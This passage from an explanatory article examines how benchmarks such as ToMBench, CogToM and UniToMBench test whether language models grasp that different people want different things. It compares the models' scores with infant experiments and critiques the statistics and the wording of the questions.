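With a weight of zero, the model ignores Lena entirely but still scores 80 per cent if most of the characters have ordinary tastes. Even the balanced average of 50 per cent would look respectable on a four-option test, where the nominal guessing rate is 25 per cent. A single overall score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model follows the person, so the congruent and incongruent scores have to appear separately.

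A written test needs both matched items, in which the character likes the more popular food, and mismatched items, in which the character likes the less popular one. With only mismatched items, a model could pass by always choosing the less popular food. Repacholi and Gopnik had both a matched and a mismatched group for the same reason. The neatest way to get both kinds of item is to write each story twice, swapping the foods and changing nothing else. It also helps to ask the model beforehand which food a stranger would probably choose. Otherwise the researcher is assuming that the model's answer would match their own idea of what is popular.

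The two pulls can also be calculated from the two scores, using the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer on each kind of item. Half the sum of the two logarithms is the pull of the person's own taste, *w* times *d*, and half the difference is the pull of the popular food. In the broccoli study, the 18-month-olds gave the woman the right food in 22 of 29 matched cases and 18 of 26 mismatched ones, so the pull of her taste was about 0.98 and that of the crackers 0.17. For the 14-month-olds, the values were –0.50 and 1.45. Taken literally, the negative value would mean that they avoided giving her what she liked, but the mismatched score comes from only eight infants.

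The calculation recovers only the product of *w* and *d*, so a model that gives Lena little weight would get the same scores as one that gives her full weight but takes "likes" to mean only a mild preference.

Researchers also often run models at a temperature of zero, as Tong and colleagues did. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's answers, and at zero the model always gives the answer it scores highest. The 73 per cent in the table then becomes 100, and the 38 per cent becomes zero. Each result shows only which option scored higher, so to measure how much weight the model gives Lena's preference, the researcher has to vary the appeal of the popular option and find the point at which the model stops choosing what she wants. A model with a weight of 1 would give Lena her broccoli over crackers, where the popular option leads by 2, but not her cold cabbage over birthday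 cake if the cake leads by 5.

All of this takes many questions, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have only 20 for some abilities. If ten of those 20 were incongruent, a model with a true success rate of 73 per cent would get between five (the average from tossing a coin) and nine of them right more than nine times in ten.

### The same rule in a model of children

The formula is a simpler version of the one in *The Child as Econometrician*, which takes its model from economists who study how consumers choose cars or refrigerators. In that model, too, the chance of choosing an option grows exponentially with its value to the chooser, and an option's value is the sum of the values of its features. A child who assumes that people choose this way can infer their preferences from their choices using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.

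In that model, people's preferences for a feature centre on zero, so nothing is attractive in general. The article notes that this may be a weakness in one case, where two-year-olds who had seen one adult consistently bring out the more interesting toys favoured her hidden toy more strongly than the model predicted. Preferences for features that most people like could instead centre on a number above zero. This would account for the result but add another adjustable number, which would play the same role as *g*.

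There is no equivalent of *w*, however. The child considers two hypotheses: that everybody has the same preferences, or that each person has their own. She averages the predictions of the two, weighted by how probable she thinks each is. If the shared hypothesis gives broccoli a 12 per cent chance and the individual one gives it 73 per cent, a child who thinks them equally likely will predict broccoli about 43 per cent of the time. A fixed weight of just over 0.5 would produce the same figure, so a middling score doesn't show which process produced it.

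The article uses the two hypotheses to explain the change between 14 and 18 months. The shared hypothesis is simpler, and it fits well enough while a child has seen few choices, mostly her own and those of relatives with similar tastes. As she sees more choices, the small differences between people become too regular to dismiss as noise. The same explanation seems hard to apply to a language model that ignored Lena's taste, because its training text contains plenty of evidence that people disagree about food.

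### The nearest "likes"

The children in these experiments mostly had to infer a preference from what someone did. Written questions often state the preference, so a model can answer without considering generic desirability or the person. If the story says "Lena likes broccoli" and the question asks what Lena will choose, a model can find the word "likes" and answer with the food beside it. That answer will be right whether or not the food is popular, so the model will appear to have a very large *w* in the formula.

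Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe a similar trick with the mirror test. A child or an animal passes by noticing a red dot in the mirror and touching her forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects something red. The robot would do what the child does without recognizing itself, and nobody would conclude that children pass the same way. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a model gives the same answers as people from whether it reaches them by the same computation.

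Better items can at least rule out particular shortcuts. In the table, the question is always whether Lena will choose crackers or broccoli, and the right answer is always broccoli. The columns show whether each strategy would give that answer.

| Story | Choose what most people like | Choose the food nearest the last "like" | Follow Lena's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena likes broccoli. | No | Yes | Yes |
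| Lena likes broccoli. Her brother Max likes crackers. | No | No | Yes |
| Lena doesn't like crackers. | No | No | Yes |
| Lena likes broccoli now. When she was small she liked crackers. | No | No | Yes |
| Lena pushed the crackers away and went back for more broccoli. | No | Nothing to go on | Yes |

If the researcher swaps the foods in every story, the first strategy gives the right answer every time and the other columns don't change. The swapped versions also reveal whether a model always answers "broccoli".

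Each control rules out only some of the simple rules a model could follow. A model that picked the first food after "Lena likes" would not be misled by the brother in the second story, but it would fail on "Lena likes sitting with Max, who eats nothing but crackers, although she always asks for broccoli herself". The order of the sentences also has to vary because, as Ma and colleagues point out, tests made by filling in a template can give answers away through sentence structure and position. If Lena always comes before Max, a model can learn to choose the first food. The negated story works best with two options, because someone who dislikes crackers might want apple or cheese just as much as broccoli.

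The last story removes the word "likes", but "pushed away" gives the answer away almost as clearly. Stricter versions could be modelled on experiments with children. *The Child as Econometrician* describes one in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box and then had to pick the toy he liked from three. They did this twice with different toys. When the box held only the kind of toy the puppet took, children picked that toy 0.96 times out of two on average. The figure rose to 1.29 when half of the toys in the box were of that kind and to 1.67 when only 18 per cent were.

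The children were right to take the box into account. A puppet with no preference would draw five red discs in a row about one time in 32 from the half-and-half box, and about one time in 5,300 from the 18 per cent box. He couldn't draw anything else from a box containing only red discs, so drawing them isn't evidence that he likes them. The task would be simple to put in writing. The puppet takes the same things in all three stories, so a model that only matched "took" with "red discs" would be equally sure of its answer each time.

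Another experiment, still unpublished when the article appeared, tested whether preschoolers judge a preference by how many times a toy is chosen or by how consistently it is chosen. A puppet chose toy A over toy C five times out of five and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The children then had to say whether he preferred A or B, though he had never had to choose between them. He had chosen B more times than A, but 86 per cent of the children said A, which he had picked every time he could.

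Ma and colleagues gave models a similar test, set on a grid of squares where a simulated character moves among objects. The model is given a description of the grid and the full list of moves, then asked whether the character has shown a preference for any of the objects. A computer can generate the layouts and movements at random, so the wording contains few clues to the answer, and the exact question is unlikely to be in any model's training data.

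### When a control asks for something else

A model may understand desires and still fail one of these harder questions for another reason. Hu and colleagues make this point about items designed to trick models, which can measure general reasoning more than theory of mind.

The best-known case concerns beliefs. In the original task, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered that she believed it was chocolate. Although such errors seem to come from repeating a familiar answer, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports a finding that many come from a weak grasp of the physical world, since a system trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. This explanation fits text-only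 models better than models also trained on images.

The controls for desire carry similar risks. A model may also struggle with negation, or with keeping track of time in the story about Lena's childhood tastes. The squirrel task requires some sense of probability, and the grid requires the model to follow a long series of moves. To check whether models could follow the moves, Ma and colleagues included a separate question about which object was closest to the character at the end. GPT-4 answered 83 per cent of these questions correctly without worked examples. Inferring preferences was still one of the weaknesses they found in that year's models, and losing track of the character's position can explain only part of it.

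Any of the written controls can have a companion question that has the same structure but doesn't mention anyone's wishes. For the negated story, the question might be "One of these two foods is in the box. It isn't the crackers. Which is it?" A model that gets this wrong has trouble with negation, so its mistakes about Lena are poor evidence that it ignored what she wanted.

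## How well do models do when two people like different things?

Three sets of test questions published between 2024 and 2026 ask language models what somebody wants when another person wants something different. Reported scores range from 5 to 95 per cent. The range is partly due to differences in model ability, but also to differences in the number of questions, their wording and the instructions in the prompt.

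### The twenty questions in ToMBench

The oldest set is ToMBench, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024. Of its 2,860 questions, 180 are about desire. Only 20 of those test discrepant desires, in which different people want different things. Another 100 are about persuasion, such as how a girl could talk her father into a trip to a noisy amusement park.

The table compares the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with 20 graduate students, who took the questions in Chinese.

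| ToMBench ability | Questions | Students, Chinese | GPT-4, Chinese | GPT-4, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepant desires | 20 | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Multiple desires | 20 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Desires' influence on actions and emotions (persuasion) | 100 | 72% | 58% | 51% |
| Desire-action contradiction | 40 | 78% | 75% | 70% |

A single score for desire hides these differences. Chen and colleagues give this model a macro-average of 72.2 per cent for desire in Chinese, which should mean that the four abilities have equal weight. But an equal-weight average of the four scores is 75.8 per cent, and counting every question equally gives 67.8. With either method, a model could do badly on discrepant desires and still get a respectable total. If every question counted equally, getting all 20 discrepant-desire questions wrong would lower the total by only 11 points.

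The multiple-desires questions are about one person who wants several things. In the published example, a boy called Mark wants a hamburger for lunch. On his way to buy one, he meets a friend who offers him a hamburger in return for help with maths homework, and the model has to say what Mark does after helping. Nobody in the story dislikes hamburgers, and a model could get every question of this kind right without distinguishing one person's tastes from another's.

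Oddly, the students scored 70 per cent on discrepant desires but 97 per cent on questions about where someone will look for an object that has moved, which children learn to answer later. Graduate students surely know that a friend may not share their tastes, so the problem is probably in the questions. For example, more than one answer seems defensible in the story about whether Li Hua will take the librarian hiking. Chen and colleagues report full agreement on the answers to all 20 questions, but they wrote the questions themselves and settled disputes by discussion. A model that scores much above 70 per cent is agreeing with the question-writers more often than educated adults did, but it needn't understand desires any better.

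### Does it help to think step by step?

Chen and colleagues gave the questions to ten models with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model to reply with only the letter of the most likely answer, and to pick a letter at random if the story didn't contain enough information. The other prompt asked the model to reason step by step before choosing. These are the percentages of correct answers on the 20 discrepant-desires questions.

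| Model | Chinese, plain | Chinese, step by step | English, plain | English, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 45 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | 35 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | 40 | 55 | 35 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 50 | 50 | 30 | 35 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 55 | 55 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 40 | 40 | 35 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 30 |
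| GPT-4, June 2023 | 70 | 65 | 40 | 65 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 50 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Average | 45.5 | 46.5 | 37 | 35.5 |

Prompting the models to reason step by step made almost no difference on average. The largest gain was in English for the June version of GPT-4, which went from 8 correct answers to 13. Even in the most favourable case, where the prompt corrected five answers and spoiled none, five changes in the same direction would happen by chance about 6 per cent of the time, the same probability as five coin tosses all landing the same way.

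Chen and colleagues found much the same across ToMBench as a whole. They suggest that writing out reasoning steps doesn't help a model that lacks a robust theory of mind, because its steps won't follow the way people reason. A simpler explanation for these questions may be that they don't have many steps. Once a model has read that Wang Fang likes quiet libraries, the remaining difficulty is deciding whose taste the question is about, and a longer answer won't settle that if the wording is ambiguous.

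The difference between the languages is harder to explain. The June version of GPT-4 got 14 of the 20 questions right in Chinese and 8 in English, although the English questions are translations of the Chinese ones. Chen and colleagues translated them with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand. Their instructions called for simple words and the present tense throughout, which can make it hard to tell a lasting preference from a passing wish. Mark "always wants to eat a hamburger at lunchtime", so the hamburger could be a habit or just that day's plan. With only 20 questions, some of the gap could also be luck.

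### Taking the character's perspective

Thiyagarajan, Parimi and colleagues (2025) later gave ToMBench's questions to five models, most of them newer, and added 1,025 scenarios of their own in *UniToMBench*. They tested whether models do better when explicitly told to take a character's perspective, comparing a plain prompt with SimToM (Wilf et al., 2023). With SimToM, the model first reduces the story to what a particular character knows, then answers the question from that character's point of view.

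The scores below are again for discrepant desires. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, which don't appear in the paper, use Wilson's method and assume that each model answered ToMBench's 20 questions. They show roughly which underlying success rates would fit each score.

| Model | Plain prompt | Interval | SimToM | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 76–99% | 55% | 34–74% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | 76–99% | 85% | 64–95% |
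| Llama 3 8B | 80% | 58–92% | 75% | 53–89% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 30–70% | 50% | 30–70% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 8–42% | 20% | 8–42% |

Twenty questions are enough to show that GPT-4o wasn't guessing when it had the plain prompt, and that it did better than GPT-4o mini. They are too few to show that it did better than Llama 3, or to distinguish a model that is right four times in five from one that is almost always right. A test would need roughly 140 separate questions for each model to have a good chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 85 per cent from one of 95 per cent.

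GPT-4o's fall from 95 to 55 per cent, or from 19 correct answers to 11, is still large enough to take seriously. Either eight right answers became wrong and none improved, or nine became wrong and the one original mistake was corrected. If SimToM made no difference, each changed answer would be equally likely to get better or worse, and a split this lopsided would occur about 0.8 per cent of the time in the first case and 2.1 per cent in the second.

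Those odds would be stronger evidence if the researchers had set out to test this one comparison. Thiyagarajan and colleagues list 36 categories of question for each of five models, which makes 180 comparisons between the two prompts. Three or four of those could look this unlikely by chance, and this was GPT-4o's largest fall in any category. The other four models together lost only 3 correct answers out of 80. The researchers also ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 rather than zero, so a second run could give a somewhat different score.

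SimToM may do harm here by leaving out information the model needs. It suits false-belief stories, in which the model has to leave out events the character didn't see. In a story about two people's tastes, the narrator may be the only one who mentions what one of them likes. If a model retells Li Hua's weekend as Li Hua sees it, it may omit Wang Fang's preference for libraries, and hiking then looks like the obvious choice. Thiyagarajan and colleagues warn that the method can make a model focus on irrelevant details or invent beliefs to fill gaps. On multiple desires, where only one person's wishes matter, GPT-4o's score rose from 90 to 95 per cent with SimToM, which fits this explanation, though the difference is only one question.

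Some of GPT-3.5's low scores may be partly due to replies in a form that the scoring didn't recognize. With SimToM, it scored 5 per cent on typical emotional reactions, such as how a boy feels when he gets a bicycle for his birthday. Chen and colleagues recorded 90 and 86 per cent for two versions of GPT-3.5 on the English questions for the same ability. A score of 5 per cent is far below what guessing would produce, and it seems unlikely that the model misjudged such simple reactions so often. If the scoring did miss some replies, the same problem could also have lowered other scores in the SimToM column, including GPT-4o's.

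The 1,025 new scenarios in UniToMBench allow a better test of the method because there are many more of them. In 500 of them, the model has to distinguish the wishes, intentions or beliefs of several people. In the published example, three friends are baking a birthday cake. Sarah wants chocolate, Lucy wants strawberry, and Tom has to break the tie. Tom prefers chocolate but thinks strawberry would be easier with the ingredients they have. The official answer is that he chooses strawberry, so a model that named the cake Tom likes would be marked wrong.

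On these 500 questions, SimToM lowered GPT-4o's score from 71.2 to 63 per cent and raised GPT-4o mini's from 55.8 to 65.8. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so neither change is likely to be due to chance. Three of the five models did worse with SimToM than without it, although Thiyagarajan and colleagues describe a meaningful increase on this kind of question. The effect seems to depend on the model, and the results give no reason to expect SimToM to help with differing tastes in general.

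### Handing Ayaka the broccoli

None of ToMBench's published examples looks much like the broccoli study. CogToM, the largest of the three sets with 8,513 questions, comes much closer with the 112 questions that Tong and colleagues call the Yummy-yucky Task.

In the published example, the model is to imagine being in a room with a woman called Ayaka. She tries a carrot and says it is bad, tries some broccoli and says it is delicious, and tries a cookie and says it isn't good. Later she holds out her hand and asks for a little more. The question begins, "You really enjoy eating cookies, but dislike eating broccoli and carrots." The model then has to choose which food it would hand her from broccoli, cookies, carrot and orange.

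This task uses role-play to give the model a taste of its own. Unlike the snack question, it isn't easy to pass by reversing that taste, because "you" dislike two foods and only one of them is the broccoli. However, Tong and colleagues define the task so that the two people's tastes always differ, which leaves no items where their tastes match to compare the scores with.

Tong and colleagues tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. The models averaged about 60 per cent on the Yummy-yucky Task and about 95 per cent on the Multiple Desires Task. Mixtral-8x7B scored nearly 100 per cent on Multiple Desires but about 65 per cent on Yummy-yucky. Llama-2-7B scored below 20 per cent on Yummy-yucky and Qwen-7B-Chat scored 5 per cent. Both scores are below chance, so these models were systematically favouring a wrong answer. The graduate students who checked the questions agreed with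 one another on every Yummy-yucky question they saw.

We can't conclude from the scores that models understand one person's desires well but struggle when two people are involved, because the two tasks differ in too many other ways. In the published Multiple Desires example, a boy called Tom finds some money and starts thinking about how to use it. He then meets his aunt, who offers to pay him to pick apples. The model has to say what Tom will do afterwards. The correct answer is that he goes to a shop to buy things, and the other options are going to the park, making apple pie and giving the money to charity. Most boys with money would also go to the shop. Nothing in the story pushes a model towards another answer, whereas Ayaka's story ends with a reminder that "you" love cookies.

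CogToM's questions also seem to be easier than ToMBench's, even where the task has the same name. Mixtral-8x7B scored 80 per cent in Chinese and 70 in English on ToMBench's multiple-desires questions, but nearly 100 on CogToM's. Mixtral answered each question in both benchmarks five times, with the options in a different order each time, but the scoring differed. If a model is right three times out of five, ToMBench gives it full credit because it counts only the most common answer, while CogToM takes the average and gives it 60 per cent.

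### What the labels cover

CogToM gives two incompatible counts of its questions on discrepant desires. Its list of tasks shows 112 questions for Yummy-yucky, 116 for persuasion and 115 for Multiple Desires. Its list of abilities shows 228 questions for multiple desires and 115 for discrepant desires.

In their task descriptions, Tong and colleagues say that both the Yummy-yucky and the persuasion questions test discrepant desires, and 112 plus 116 is 228. The two labels in the list of abilities must have been swapped. So CogToM has 228 questions on discrepant desires, but about half of them ask how to change somebody's mind. The average scores of 60 and 95 per cent come from the separate tasks, so the mix-up doesn't affect them.

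The persuasion questions also make results harder to compare. The story about the girl, her father and the noisy amusement park appears in both ToMBench and CogToM in almost the same words, but ToMBench lists it under desires' influence on actions and emotions, while CogToM lists it under discrepant desires. A score for discrepant desires can therefore mean quite different things in the two sets, and only scores for individual tasks are safe to compare.

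CogToM also has 490 questions about twins who disagree, which make up more than half of its questions on desire. But in these questions the twins' wishes compete, as when one wants hotpot and the other wants steamed fish.

### How current models would do

The 60 per cent average on the Yummy-yucky Task doesn't show how often a typical model gives Ayaka the right food, because it could combine near-perfect scores from the best models with very low scores from others. Nine of the 22 models are small, with between 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and several date from 2023. If eight of the 22 scored 5 per cent, as Qwen-7B-Chat did, the other fourteen would have to average about 91 per cent to bring the overall figure to 60. The real scores may be spread quite differently.

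Some indirect evidence suggests that GPT-5.1, one of the strongest models in the study, can do the task. It wrote most of CogToM's questions, using examples from Tong and colleagues, and drafted an answer to each. Two graduate students then answered each question independently, and on Yummy-yucky both students' answers always matched GPT-5.1's drafts. This isn't a test score, because writing a question together with its answer is easier than answering somebody else's. Still, it would be surprising if a model that could reliably identify which food Ayaka should get failed to choose it from a list of four.

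Across all 46 tasks, early models such as Llama-2 scored between 45 and 55 per cent, while Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.1 scored above 80 per cent. Tong and colleagues describe overall performance on desire tasks as close to the ceiling, with most results between 80 and 95 per cent. The newest models in the three studies date from late 2025.

### Do models learn things in the wrong order?

Children can usually say what someone with different tastes will choose before they understand that people can hide their feelings. Tong and colleagues report that a considerable share of the models they tested show the reverse, which they call a "developmental inversion". They ordered six CogToM tasks by when children master them. Qwen-7B-Chat scored 5 per cent on the first, the Yummy-yucky Task. It scored 28, 52, 40 and 68 per cent on the next four, and 71 per cent on the last, which tests hidden emotions.

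The description is accurate for that model, and a child with Qwen's scores would be very unusual. In GPT-5.1, a stronger model, Tong and colleagues point instead to a weakness on the See-Know Task, which tests understanding of how people's knowledge depends on what they can perceive. GPT-5.1 scored 62 per cent on that task, compared with 96 per cent on hidden emotions. This is a shortcoming, but it is no reason to expect GPT-5.1 to hand Ayaka a cookie.

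ToMBench's questions cover some of the same abilities, so they allow a rough check. The table lists the abilities from left to right in the order children master them. Thiyagarajan and colleagues obtained the scores for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o mini with the plain prompt.

| Who answered | Discrepant desires | False belief about location | Hidden emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students, in Chinese | 70% | 97% | 95% |
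| GPT-4, June 2023, in English | 40% | 88.5% | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 76% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | 77.5% | 75% |

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the graduate students both scored lower on the skill children develop first than on skills that develop later. Graduate students can't have developed these skills in reverse order, so the low scores in the first column probably reflect ToMBench's 20 questions more than the abilities of whoever answered them. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 did well on those 20 questions and don't show the reversed pattern.

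Ambiguous questions can't explain the CogToM results in the same way. The students who checked its questions agreed on all the Yummy-yucky answers but on only 86 per cent of those about hidden emotions. The Yummy-yucky task was therefore easier for them, as it is for children, but it was harder for Qwen-7B-Chat.

Tong and colleagues explain this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. In their view, models learn sophisticated social knowledge from patterns in text but lack the grounding in perception and a body that children start with. This fits some of CogToM's other results well. For example, the median score was only about 20 per cent on questions about what someone standing elsewhere in a room can see.

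It is a poor explanation for the Yummy-yucky Task because the written version doesn't require the model to perceive anything. The text states that Ayaka says the broccoli is delicious.

A more likely explanation is that rewriting the tasks changed their difficulty. Nobody reminded Repacholi and Gopnik's toddlers how much they loved crackers just before they chose, but CogToM puts such a reminder in the question and adds a third food. The hidden-emotion questions seem to have become easier. In one, classmates laugh at a boy's essay while he forces a smile, and the model has to say whether he really feels happy, nervous, sad or excited. A model could probably get that right by knowing how people feel when others laugh at them. Tong and colleagues compared their models' results with the ages at which children pass the original tasks, but no children answered the rewritten questions.

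GPT-5.1 helped write the questions, and Tong and colleagues kept the form of each question the same throughout a task, so the 112 Yummy-yucky questions are probably close variations on Ayaka's story. A model that made one consistent error, such as choosing whatever food the question has just praised, would fail nearly all of them. Qwen-7B-Chat's score of 5 per cent may therefore reflect a single error repeated about a hundred times, which is a much narrower failing than not understanding that tastes differ.

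The team's checks on the questions may also have raised GPT-5.1's score on hidden emotions. A reviewer found fault with about 8 per cent of those questions or their draft answers, and with none of the Yummy-yucky ones. The team revised or discarded the faulty questions. Discarding questions that GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly would make the remaining ones easier for it, so its 96 per cent could be slightly too high. This can't explain a gap as large as the one between 96 and 62, and it doesn't apply to Qwen-7B-Chat, which wrote none of the questions.

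Researchers could measure how much of the inversion comes from the reminder by deleting the sentence about what "you" enjoy from all 112 questions and running the small models again. If Qwen-7B-Chat then chose broccoli for Ayaka most of the time, its problem would be keeping an assigned taste separate from hers. If it still chose the cookie, the reminder would not be the cause.

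## How well do models do when two people's desires cannot both be met?

Neither ToMBench nor CogToM includes a full version of the boat story or the sticker game, the competing-desires tasks that psychologists use with three-year-olds. CogToM's Twin Disagreement task comes closest. Other tests feature people who disagree, but often both could get what they want, or the question is about something else.

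The ATOMS classification may partly explain why benchmarks rarely test desires that cannot both be met. It has a category for people who want different things, called discrepant desires, but none for people whose wishes exclude each other. A team that writes questions for each ability on the list therefore has no reason to include such conflicts. Even discrepant desires are rare in tests for models. Tong and colleagues compared CogToM with 11 earlier benchmarks and credit only two of them, ToMBench and NegotiationToM, with covering them.

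### The twins' birthday dinner

In CogToM's example, it is the birthday of twins Luna and Lluvia. Their father suggests pizza, their mother wants to cook at home, Luna wants hotpot and Lluvia wants steamed fish. The first two questions ask what each twin would do if she had the final choice. The next two ask how each would feel if the family went to a hotpot restaurant, and the fifth asks who would be happy if they went out for steamed fish. With five questions per story, the 490 questions cover 98 stories.

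The twins' wishes are incompatible, at least for that evening, because the family eats together in one restaurant. Schünemann and colleagues give a similar example of such a conflict, a race that only one runner can win. The wrong answers are also well chosen. When the question is where Luna would take everyone, the other three options are what her father, mother and sister want, so a model that mixes up the family members will probably get it wrong.

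Tong and colleagues chart the models' scores on this task but do not give the numbers. Most of their results for desire as a whole were at least 80 per cent. Two graduate students gave the same answer to 98.6 per cent of the twin questions they checked, and on 97.7 per cent both agreed with GPT-5.1's draft answer.

A model could score 80 per cent on the twin stories and still miss Lluvia's disappointment at the hotpot restaurant every time. This would happen if it assumed that anyone would be happy with a birthday dinner out but got the other four questions about each story right. On ToMBench, Chen and colleagues also counted a story as correct only if every question about it was answered correctly. The models' scores fell by at least 20 points, while the graduate students' average fell from 85.4 to 71.8 per cent. Scoring the twin stories this way would show whether a model is right about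 both twins or only the one who gets her way.

Even then, a model could answer by considering one twin at a time, which was Priewasser's objection to the boat story. None of the five questions is about whether both girls can have what they want. Without a companion story in which the twins eat separately, the scores also can't show whether the conflict makes any difference. Neither hotpot nor steamed fish is an obvious favourite, so the example reveals little about whether popular tastes interfere with a model's answers.

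### Talking a father round

ToMBench and CogToM share a question in which the model must choose how a girl called Xiaohong should persuade her father to go to the noisy amusement park. She could find evidence that parks now keep the noise down, tell him how much she wants to go, offer to go somewhere else, or suggest a quieter time. CogToM's official answer is to find the evidence about noise.

Xiaohong's desire and her father's can both be met. He objects to the park because he wants to avoid noise, so a quiet park would suit them both. In the official answer, his desire stays the same and his belief about the park changes. A model has to infer the reason for his objection, but it doesn't have to reason about desires that can't both be met.

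The answer is also debatable, since going at a quieter time would address the same objection. The parents are free today, a Saturday, which counts against CogToM's suggestion of a weekday, but ToMBench's English version of that option also suggests the early morning. The graduate students who took ToMBench scored about 70 per cent on persuasion, their lowest score on any of its eight tasks. After discussion, the question-writers agreed on 95 per cent of the persuasion answers, also the lowest figure for any task.

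In CogToM, by contrast, the two students who checked each persuasion question always agreed with each other. This may be because Tong and colleagues had shown them worked examples for the tasks, while Chen and colleagues gave their students none. Students are less likely to disagree once they know to look for the option that answers the stated objection.

The ten models in ToMBench averaged 50 per cent on persuasion in Chinese and 49 in English. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had the highest score, 64 per cent in English. With step-by-step prompting, the averages fell to 46 and 45. Thiyagarajan and colleagues later recorded 65.8 per cent for both GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B, not far below the students. Telling GPT-4o to take the character's perspective raised its score by only about one point.

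GPT-5.1 had trouble with these questions, even though it wrote most of the ones in CogToM. Its draft answer differed from the one both students chose on 17 per cent of them, by far the highest rate of disagreement among CogToM's desire tasks. The students reported no faults in the questions, so GPT-5.1's answers seem to have been the problem. Knowing which options it chose would help distinguish a tendency to pick compromises from a misreading of the father's objection.

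NegotiationToM, which Chunkit Chan and colleagues published in 2024, tests models on bargaining between people who rank the same goods. Such people can still have compatible desires. If two neighbours are dividing firewood and apples, and one cares most about the firewood and the other about the apples, both can have their first choice. One of them has to lose out only if both put the same thing first and there isn't enough of it. A bargaining test would therefore need to report the two kinds of case separately before its scores could show how well models handle competing desires.

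### Which cake does Tom choose?

In UniToMBench's birthday cake story, Sarah and Lucy disagree, but the question is about Tom, who has to break the tie. Schünemann and colleagues distinguish conflicts between two people from conflicts within one person, such as someone who wants to lose weight but also wants a cookie. Tom's conflict is the second kind because he has to weigh his preference for chocolate against the convenience of strawberry, which is the official answer.

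A child who reasoned only from objective facts, as Perner thinks three-year-olds do, could get this right. The friends need a cake and the ingredients suit strawberry, so the child could predict that Tom will choose strawberry without considering Tom's own taste.

The story describes what Tom thinks about the ingredients, so a reader can also reach the answer "strawberry" by considering his beliefs, and many people choose whatever is convenient. But Sarah and Lucy may have asked him because they wanted to know which cake he liked better.

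The wording also hints strongly at strawberry. The easier cake comes after "but", where English speakers tend to put the consideration that wins, and strawberry is the last flavour in the story. The sentence could just as well read "Tom thinks strawberry would be easier but prefers chocolate." If a model then switched to chocolate, it would be following the sentence's emphasis, as many readers would, rather than weighing Tom's taste against the ingredients.

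If many of the 500 questions in this part of UniToMBench resemble this one, they measure something quite different from the desire questions in ToMBench. The models' scores are some evidence of such a difference. With the plain prompt, Llama 3 8B scored 74.4 per cent on the 500 questions and the larger Gemma 2 27B scored 66 per cent, but Gemma led by nearly 16 points on ToMBench's persuasion questions.

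### When somebody wants to do harm

None of CogToM's five desire tasks involves a wicked desire, such as the boy's desire to have a painting torn up. The closest questions in either benchmark are about harmful intentions.

ToMBench has 40 questions about people whose actions contribute to the same result for different reasons. In one story, Emily takes home the wrong library book, one that a blind person is waiting for. Kate, who works at the library, notices the mistake but says nothing. A blind person has recently cheated her. The model has to choose a likely reason for her silence. One option, which the story suggests, is that she dislikes blind people. Two others are much more innocent reasons, that she was too busy to speak up or that she expected Emily to notice the mistake and return the book.

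Neither the June 2023 version of GPT-4 nor the November version seems to have had a habit of softening bad motives, at least when choosing from a list that included kinder explanations. In English, the June version got 90 per cent of the 40 questions right and the November version got 95 per cent, the same as the students in Chinese. If the other stories also pair an honest mistake with a deliberate wrong, a model that always chose the charitable explanation would miss about half of the questions.

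CogToM's 186 questions on harmful intention are harder to interpret. In the example, a doctor asks Xiao Wang to add some fluid to a patient's infusion bottle. In one version, the label warns of a fatal overdose and Xiao Wang adds the fluid anyway, but it is harmless saline and the patient's condition stabilizes. The model has to pick this version as the one in which the intention was harmful and the outcome was not.

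Tong and colleagues name this as one of the tasks on which models do markedly worse than on others in the same category. Models may tend not to attribute malice, or they may have trouble comparing intention with outcome in four versions of the story. The story also never says that Xiao Wang wants to hurt anyone, so a reader could suppose that he trusted the doctor more than the label.

Both benchmarks score only the letter the model chooses. A refusal would count as a wrong answer, and a softened account of someone's motives would show up only if it matched one of the options. The scores therefore can't show whether a model would describe a cruel wish plainly in its own words, tone it down or decline to discuss it.

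### One lever and two lunches

A written test could come much closer to the experiments with children. Here is a possible story, which borrows its main idea from Rakoczy's sticker game:

> A canteen machine is about to serve one dish, which Ida and Bo will share. It will serve pizza if the lever goes left, or liver and onions if the lever goes right. Ida wants liver and onions, although she knows it will give her a stomach ache. Bo wants pizza. There is nothing else to eat today.

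The first two questions are which way Ida and Bo each want the lever to go, with the options "left", "right" and "doesn't mind". The third is whether both can get the dish they want. Ida and Bo name dishes, but the first two questions are about the lever, so a model can't answer them by copying a word from the story. Ida's wish goes against both popular taste and her own good. To answer the third question, a model has to consider the two wishes together, which CogToM's questions about the twins never require.

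A second version covers wicked desires, like the puppet theatre that Schünemann and colleagues used. The machine works as before, but the people are different:

> Ida never eats liver and onions, but she loves pizza. Bo is happy to eat either. He wants Ida to go hungry.

Bo will eat equally well either way, so only his wish to see Ida go hungry gives him a reason to prefer the liver. For comparison, a kind version ends with "He wants Ida to enjoy her lunch." The table shows the answer each strategy would give.

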